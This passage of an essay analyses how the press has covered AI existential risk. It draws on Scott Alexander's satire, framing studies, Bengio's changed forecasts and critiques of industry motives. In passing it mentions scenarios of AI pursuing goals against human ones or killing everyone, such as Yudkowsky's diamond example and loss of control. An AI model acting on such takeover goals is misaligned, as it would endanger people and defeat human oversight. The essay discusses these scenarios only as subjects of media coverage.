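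These figures don't fit the idea of a newspaper spreading panic about AI. But Sofge was complaining about stories on AI risk, and most of the optimism came from articles on other subjects, such as medicine and self-driving cars. The figures don't show that Alexander was right either. Fast and Horvitz counted mentions, and their description of loss of control gives "Skynet" as an example, so a careful summary of Bostrom and a joke about the Terminator could both be counted.

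For tone, a better source is Jones (2015), in *Reading risk in online news articles about artificial intelligence*, a master's project at the University of Alberta. Jones searched four newspapers, The New York Times, The Guardian, The Sydney Morning Herald and The Toronto Star, for articles from 2014 containing the words "artificial intelligence". He gathered 340 and narrowed them to 105 that argued at length about good or bad outcomes. He identified three frames:

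- *Competition*: war, lost jobs, and rivalry with China or the big technology companies.
- *Nature*: technology as a threat to human relationships and identity.
- *Artifice*: comparisons with popular fiction, magic and religious faith.

Jones found the headlines mostly combative and negative. One in The Sydney Morning Herald was "Beware killer robots", and four days after Alexander's post The Guardian ran one about "killer viruses, rogue AI and the paperclip apocalypse". Stories of this kind almost always mentioned the Terminator. Jones also describes a New York Times article that opened with the 33 workplace deaths and injuries robots had caused in the United States over 30 years, though factory accidents have little to do with AI risk.

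Jones sorted the articles alone and chose ones that argued about outcomes, which probably made his sample gloomier than AI coverage as a whole. That may be why he found much darker coverage than Fast and Horvitz did, although both studies used The New York Times. Their findings are compatible, since most coverage of AI was cheerful and the small part about catastrophe was dramatic and full of references to films. This is a good answer to anyone who reads the satire as a complaint that the press ignored AI risk, but a weaker answer to items 1 and 5, which are about that kind of drama.

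### Alexander uses the method again

FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange whose founder was a major funder of effective altruism, collapsed in 2022. Alexander later imagined a reporter asking why anyone should trust the forecasts of a climatologist who hadn't foreseen the mass shooting that wounded him.

Alexander had already used substitution more seriously in July 2021, against the economist Daron Acemoglu. Acemoglu had written in The Washington Post that we should be afraid, "not of what AI might become, but of what it is now". According to MIT News's summary of the article, he wanted oversight because AI was already affecting the labour market, criminal justice and democratic politics. These effects don't imply that superintelligence is harmless, but Acemoglu concluded that people should stop worrying about it.

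In *Contra Acemoglu On...Oh God, We're Doing This Again, Aren't We?*, Alexander applied Acemoglu's argument to climate change. By that reasoning, nobody needs to worry that climate change could cause mass famine by 2100, because it is contributing to hurricanes and wildfires now. Similarly, a 0.5% fall in the Dow yesterday would be a reason to stop worrying about a future economic collapse. Alexander also questioned the present harm that Acemoglu stressed most. Acemoglu's own research had found that workplaces exposed to AI hired fewer people for non-AI jobs, but had found no detectable effect on employment across whole occupations or industries.

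A reader called Eugene Norman objected that the climate analogy fails because present and future climate damage are stages of the same process, whereas narrow AI may never lead to superintelligence. He was sure it wouldn't, because he thought nothing in the algorithms could become self-aware.

Alexander answered in *Highlights From The Comments On Acemoglu And AI* that programs with no self-awareness already beat people at chess and Go. He cited the computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra, who compared asking whether a computer can think to asking whether a submarine can swim. Alexander added that a submarine can still launch a nuclear attack even if you prove that it can't swim.

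Alexander also denied that there is a sharp line between narrow and general AI. A formula that scores prisoners for parole will never do anything else. But DeepMind's AlphaZero learned Go by playing against itself, then mastered chess and shogi with the same method. He expected such methods to extend to video games, then to writing, and eventually to whole careers.

This is a good reply, but it is an argument about AI that doesn't follow from the climate comparison. The comparison showed only that the argument in Acemoglu's article was missing a step. Norman proposed one, but even if Norman was right about AI, Acemoglu hadn't made that argument.

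Other readers offered their own analogies. One imagined an engineer in Constantinople in 1400 who sees gunpowder weapons improving and warns that they will one day destroy whole cities. He is more or less right, but his Gunpowder Safety Committee can do nothing useful about nuclear weapons because nobody knows what an isotope is. Alexander replied that comparing AI to cases where worry would have been a mistake makes worry about AI look like a mistake, and vice versa. That is a fair warning about any analogy meant to show how dangerous AI is, but it mostly doesn't apply to the satire's nine items, because they test ways of reporting.

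Some readers defended Acemoglu by arguing that public attention is limited, so worry about superintelligence leaves less for present harms. In *When Does Worrying About Things Trade Off Against Worrying About Other Things?*, Alexander tried six more substitutions. He asked, for example, whether anyone would write that we should worry about the civil war in Ethiopia instead of nuclear war, or about pneumonia deaths instead of pandemic preparedness. All six sounded odd to him, and he joked that near-term and long-term AI risk must be the only two worries in the world that compete for attention. That would answer jason, since it would mean the press argues this way only about AI. But Alexander himself had thought of exceptions, such as people who tell opponents of abortion to worry about the health of newborns instead.

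Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether worry about existential risk from AI reduces concern about its immediate harms. In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, they report three survey experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Some participants read five headlines and opening lines about AI as an existential threat, others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. The existential headlines raised people's ratings of AI's capacity to cause a catastrophe, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale in two of the experiments. They didn't consistently reduce concern about immediate harms, which people rated as more likely whatever they had read.

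In the second experiment, however, the existential headlines lowered the rated impact of immediate harms by 0.42 points on a ten-point scale. The drop was just short of statistical significance after correction for multiple tests, and the third and largest experiment didn't reproduce it.

Experiments in which people read five headlines once are also a poor model of years of news, and the critics' claim is often about institutions. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to funding, expertise and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can obscure documented harms. Some critics also argue that talk of extinction feeds hype and investment, which then crowd out work on present harms. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025)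 offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT brought in the investment, and that the faster development then made more people worry about extinction.

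## How coverage changed up to 2026

Five years after the satire, the BBC asked AI researchers what they thought of a new Terminator film. BBC News' *Why Terminator* (2019) begins with Arnold Schwarzenegger's "I'll be back" and reports that people in labs at Cambridge, Facebook and Amazon feared the film would mislead the public. Yoshua Bengio told the BBC that "we are very far from super-intelligent AI systems", and that there might be fundamental obstacles to getting much beyond human intelligence. Edward Grefenstette, a researcher at Facebook, said an uncontrollable, all-powerful AI was "not going to happen". The article then describes harm that AI was already doing, such as the facial recognition that helps track and oppress Uighurs in China.

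Further down, the BBC criticised outlets that had used Terminator stills in stories about small technical advances. Joanna Bryson, a computer scientist at the University of Bath, wanted to see photos of the cubicles where people develop AI. The BBC put the Terminator at the top of its own article and ended by asking readers to be honest about whether they would have clicked without a killer robot.

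One article has the film opening (item 1), the "not yet" (item 2) and the film picture (item 5), and its writer clearly knew about the picture. The references to the film are excusable because the film was the news. The discussion of present harms somewhat resembles item 6, where the reporter moves from an asteroid to landslides, but the oppression of a minority is far more serious than a blocked road.

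The weak part of the BBC's coverage is its reassurance. The BBC listed what AI systems could do in 2019 (play Go, recognise faces) and what they couldn't (control the body of a mouse), though it added that researchers were unsure how fast AI would improve. Scientific American's *Artificial Intelligence Is Not a Threat—Yet* has the same reassurance in its headline, including the "yet" that Alexander wrote for the carbon dioxide scientists in his satire.

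Vox's coverage had changed more. Like Alexander's first item, the passage Electronic Design quoted from Timothy B. Lee's 2014 rebuttal of Bostrom starts with the Terminator and Matrix films before mentioning "thinkers who think this kind of scenario is a real danger".

In December 2018 Vox published Kelsey Piper's *The Case for Taking AI Seriously as a Threat to Humanity*. CHAI (2018), the research centre that Stuart Russell founded at Berkeley, noted that Piper had quoted him. She explained the subject through nine questions. She blamed much of the confusion on people using the word "AI" for so many things, as the first commenter under the satire had done. She also reported that some sceptics thought advanced AI too distant to be worth thinking about now, while others worried that hype about AI's power might kill the field.

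This is the kind of article Alexander was asking for in his satire. But it ran in Future Perfect, Vox's section for causes such as climate change and animal welfare, so it is weak evidence of how an ordinary newsroom would have covered the subject.

### The expert who said "very far"

Bengio no longer believes what he told the BBC. In *Personal and Psychological Dimensions of AI Researchers Confronting AI Catastrophic Risks* (August 2023), he wrote that he used to think human-level AI was plausible but decades to centuries away. He had read a draft of Russell's 2019 book on the danger of AI and understood the arguments, but he still believed the field was on a good course.

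When OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT at the end of November 2022, Bengio first looked for its failures and found some. Within a month or two, he was increasingly impressed. GPT-4, a stronger model, then showed clear progress in deliberate reasoning, the ability he had thought was missing. OpenAI probably achieved this without any new basic principle. Bengio now estimated, with 90% confidence, that human-level AI was 5 to 20 years away.

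The BBC seems to have reported Bengio accurately in 2019. But "very far" was an estimate, and he later shortened it by decades over a few months. The new estimate could also be wrong, and Bengio says that his views in general could be. Still, a reader who relaxed in 2019 because an eminent scientist said "very far" was relying on an estimate that was much less certain than it sounded.

Bengio also tells a story that explains item 2 better than anything in the comments on the satire. In 1939 the physicists Enrico Fermi and Leo Szilard disagreed about what it meant to be conservative about a nuclear chain reaction. Fermi, who gave it about a 10% chance, thought it meant playing down the possibility. Szilard thought it meant assuming the reaction would happen and taking precautions. Fermi's approach suits a scientist who doesn't want to claim too much, but Szilard's is better for someone who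 has to decide what to do.

Alexander's "more conservative scientists", who tell laypeople not to worry, are conservative in Fermi's sense of playing down a possible danger. Their readers probably want to know whether to take precautions.

Bengio also complained about the press. In May 2023 the BBC reported in a headline that he felt "lost" over his life's work. He says he never said this to the BBC or anyone else. He had told the BBC that the situation was emotionally challenging for people who had built their careers on the idea of doing something good for society. None of the nine items covers this fault of reporting an argument about a danger as a story about one man's feelings.

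Yoshua Bengio was still worried three years later. In *Yoshua Bengio thinks he knows how to build safe superintelligence* (80000_Hours, 2026), he told Robert Wiblin that even a 1% chance of something going really badly wrong was unacceptable to him.

### The turn of 2023

Bengio's change of mind was one of several public events that spring. In March, more than a thousand people from universities, politics and the technology industry signed an open letter calling for a six-month pause in training AI systems more powerful than GPT-4. In early May, newspapers reported that Geoffrey Hinton, whose work on neural networks helped make such systems possible, had left Google and was warning of an existential risk. On 30 May, the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit, published a one-sentence statement that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority, alongside pandemics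 and nuclear war. Hundreds of executives and academics signed it, including the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic.

The people who ran the leading AI companies were now seriously placing AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war, two of the dangers Alexander had put in AI's place as a joke. It also became much harder to present the worry about AI as something that only nerds outside the field believed in.

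Newspapers also compared AI with nuclear weapons or climate impacts. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* summarises a study by João Magalhães and Rik Smit, which found that such comparisons were common in The New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023.

Nerlich searched a news database on 8 June 2023 for articles containing "existential risk" together with AI. She found over 2,000 in English since 2005, with a clear rise from about 2017, and about 200 in British newspapers. The counts show that the phrase had caught on, but they don't measure how well journalists explained it, and they leave out stories about machines wiping out humanity that never used the phrase.

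She writes that 2015 began with Hawking and more than 1,000 scientists signing a letter against a military AI arms race, but her source is a newspaper from August. She appears to have merged that letter with the January one on research priorities, whose language Popular Science called "intentionally optimistic". Merging them makes the January letter sound like an alarm, the mistake Sofge had complained about.

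The old pictures and openings remained in use after coverage changed. Freethink's *Media has a blind spot when covering the AI panic* collects examples from 2023, including a Time cover that read "THE END OF HUMANITY" with the letters A and I highlighted, and a headline about evil superhuman robots rising up "Like the Terminator!" Nerlich describes a cartoon that reverses item 3 of Alexander's satire, this time with deliberate humor. In it, a man in a pub says that AI could kill humans within two years, but on the plus side we can stop worrying about climate change.

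### What the counts show

Several research groups have counted how often this kind of coverage appeared. Examples like these are easy to collect and can give the impression that the press wrote about little else.

*Disappointment or hype?* (Vicsek, Feher and Nguyen, 2026) examined 208 articles about AI published in The New York Times, The Washington Post and The Wall Street Journal between July 2021 and June 2022, the last quiet year before ChatGPT. Over half mentioned the technology's limitations, but only a few mentioned a threat to humanity, and only five mentioned massive job losses. The word "superintelligence" hardly came up, and journalists who did use such terms tended to treat them as hype. If these newspapers mishandled AI risk that year, it was mainly by barely covering it, a problem Alexander's satire doesn't address.

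The release of ChatGPT first increased the amount of AI coverage. *An Alien in the Newsroom* (2024) compares headlines from ten European and American newspapers in the six months before ChatGPT's release and the six months after. The number of headlines about AI rose from 273 to 1,409. Negative sentiment rose by 59% and positive sentiment fell by 26%.

The study, by two researchers at the University of Málaga, also includes an index of "AI anxiety", which scores headlines on features such as clickbait, talk of the future, and treating AI as an independent agent. The index rose by 61% in regional papers but fell by 7% in national ones. I wouldn't put much weight on the exact figures, because the components of the index aren't statistically very consistent with one another, but the results suggest that the national papers became gloomier without becoming more lurid.

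Allaham, Kieslich and Diakopoulos (2025) made the largest of these counts in *Informing AI Risk Assessment with News Media*. They scraped 31,252 articles dated January 2022 to October 2024 from news sites in the United States, Britain, India, Australia, Israel and South Africa. Using a language model, they identified 12,385 articles that reported some harm from AI and sorted the harms into seven categories. An article could count in several categories.

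| Category of harm | Share of the 12,385 articles | United States | Britain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social, economic and environmental | 36% | 37.4% | 36.8% |
| Malicious use | 33% | 31.1% | 38.0% |
| Safety, failures and limitations of AI systems | 19% | 20.1% | 18.9% |

The first column adds up the figures for the six countries. Social, economic and environmental harms came first overall, mostly because nearly two thirds of the articles were American. Malicious use was ahead in Britain, India, Australia and Israel.

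AI risk falls mainly in the third category, which includes systems that pursue goals in conflict with human ones. But the category also includes chatbots that are merely unreliable and systems that nobody can explain, so the share of articles about losing control of AI must be smaller than 19%. Allaham and colleagues don't say how much smaller. The whole category makes up under 8% of everything they scraped.

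In the paper's American examples, left-leaning outlets wrote about ChatGPT's crude guardrails, while right-leaning ones wrote about extinction and loss of control. The paper's sample leaves out most paywalled articles.

These figures are hard to reconcile with *the ai technopanic and its effects*, which maintains that existential risk "gets most of the attention" while other risks are played down. That claim is wrong about what news sites published, but it may be true of some policy debates. It might also be true of prominence, since a count of articles gives a Time cover no more weight than a paragraph on page 14.

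For a master's thesis at the University of Vienna, *Emotional Tone and Foresight in Media Discourse on Artificial Intelligence (2018–2024)*, Paluch (2026) used software to count emotional and future-oriented words in 14,752 American articles from 14 outlets. Over the seven years, the tone became slightly more negative, while talk about the future became slightly more positive. Each change was roughly a fifth of a standard deviation, too small for a reader to notice. ChatGPT's release made no significant difference to either measure across the outlets as a whole. The word counts don't distinguish hope about office productivity from hope about human survival, but they don't support the idea that the press became increasingly panicked.

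None of these counts goes past 2024. Two newspaper-style columns published since ChatGPT's release illustrate how the older habits can persist or change for the better, but two columns can't show how common either outcome is.

Howard Kurtz, a media analyst at Fox News, takes the dire warnings seriously but still compares AI to fiction, writing that "we created this Frankenstein" and that it is starting to act like a monster. He finds it strange that AI's creators didn't, or couldn't, build in some safety measures. Armstrong had used the example of a spam filter to explain why that is hard. Readers who are given the Frankenstein comparison instead of that explanation will probably conclude that the engineers were careless.

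The Guardian columnist Emma Brockes starts from something closer to item 4, the late paycheck. She asks ChatGPT about her fear of ending up in a permanent underclass and gets a soothing answer, which she calls "quite sweet, really, wholly witless". She argues that the chatbot on her own screen misleads her because it is so unlike what governments, armies or rogue actors might do with AI, so she doesn't present it as a small example of the danger. The greatest danger, she says, is a failure of imagination. This is a good way to use the reader's own life, and a better one than the satire's example of the cookie shopper.

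### Warnings as a sales pitch

In 2014 the best-known people warning about AI risk were philosophers, physicists and Elon Musk. By 2026 the heads of AI companies had joined them, so critics could argue that the warnings were good for business. None of the satire's nine items contains a similar argument.

Writing for AlgorithmWatch, a group that monitors automated decision-making, Nicolas Kayser-Bril (2026) argues in *How “existential risk” became the AI industry’s most successful strategy* that AI companies draw attention away from present harms by talking up future ones. He considers this a new tactic and contrasts it with that of the American cigarette companies, whose executives met in 1953 and decided to answer the evidence against smoking by asking for more research.

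Kayser-Bril's evidence is mostly about timing and conduct. In March 2023 Musk and other executives called for a pause, but none of them paused. European politicians were then negotiating the AI Act, which the companies had reason to fear. That September Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the wording of the extinction statement and, moments later, praised the industry's voluntary rules in the United States. Some months after that she pushed to weaken much of the Act. Kayser-Bril thinks the executives noticed that the story worked, and doesn't think they planned it at a secret meeting.

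Some of this is persuasive. Reporters should ask why a man who calls for a pause hasn't paused, and a company shouldn't get to write its own rules because it admits that its product might end civilisation. There is also independent evidence that industry shapes the news. Nielsen's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* cites a 2018 study of British coverage in which nearly 60% of articles were tied to industry products, initiatives or announcements. Vicsek and colleagues found that 71% of articles were mainly positive when everyone quoted had a stake in the AI product discussed, compared with 12% when nobody quoted had one. But both findings are about companies getting favourable coverage for what they sell, and neither shows that talk of extinction helps them.

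The charge fails as an argument that the danger isn't real, for the same reason as the "meteorology nerds" argument in item 7. A speaker's motive is a reason to check the claim, but it can't show that the claim is false. The motive also doesn't fit many of the speakers. Bengio describes how painful it was to have to question the value of his own research. Hinton left his company. Bostrom published *Superintelligence* more than a year before OpenAI existed. Asterisk's *Why Worry?* replies that one can take the threat seriously without uncritically accepting everything the heads of OpenAI, DeepMind or Anthropic say about it.

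Kayser-Bril tries a substitution of his own. He notes that the nuclear industry has always played down the risk of catastrophe rather than advertised it, and he takes the contrast as a sign that the AI companies are cunning. It could equally mean that some of their executives believe what they are saying, because frightening the public about a product is usually a bad way to sell it.

Magalhães's version of the charge doesn't depend on anyone's motives. He argues that journalists have served the big technology companies by presenting AI as *inevitable*, and that they should have given more space to people who call for radical resistance to it. This seems to me the better criticism, because a story can explain the danger well and still leave out the possibility of not building AI.

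### The complaint about alarm

Freethink blames nearly the opposite people. It attributes the alarm of 2023 to the rationalist and effective altruist movements, whose members want to slow or stop AI, and says reporters failed to tell readers this. It names Alexander among the leading figures, along with the movements' biggest funders, including Jaan Tallinn of Skype and the Cambridge centre. It suggests that reporters covering fears of AI out of control should say who is giving the warning, what ideas lie behind it and who pays for their work.

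Freethink also suggests, plausibly, that outlets keep publishing lurid stories because people read them. A Guardian writer said in 2023 that his piece on worst-case scenarios for AI had drawn five times as many readers as his piece on best cases. Freethink adds that the mood has since moved from threat towards opportunity, so its complaint is mostly about one bad year.

The advice about funding is sound, and reporters should also apply it to optimists with shares in AI companies. But Freethink doesn't assess the risk itself. It describes how Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, thinks an AI told to make diamonds could kill everyone. It then calls the scenario "riddled with holes" without naming any, and says that "the validity of the claims hardly matters". A reader deciding whether to worry about a hurricane would want to know how dangerous it is as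 well as who pays the meteorologists.
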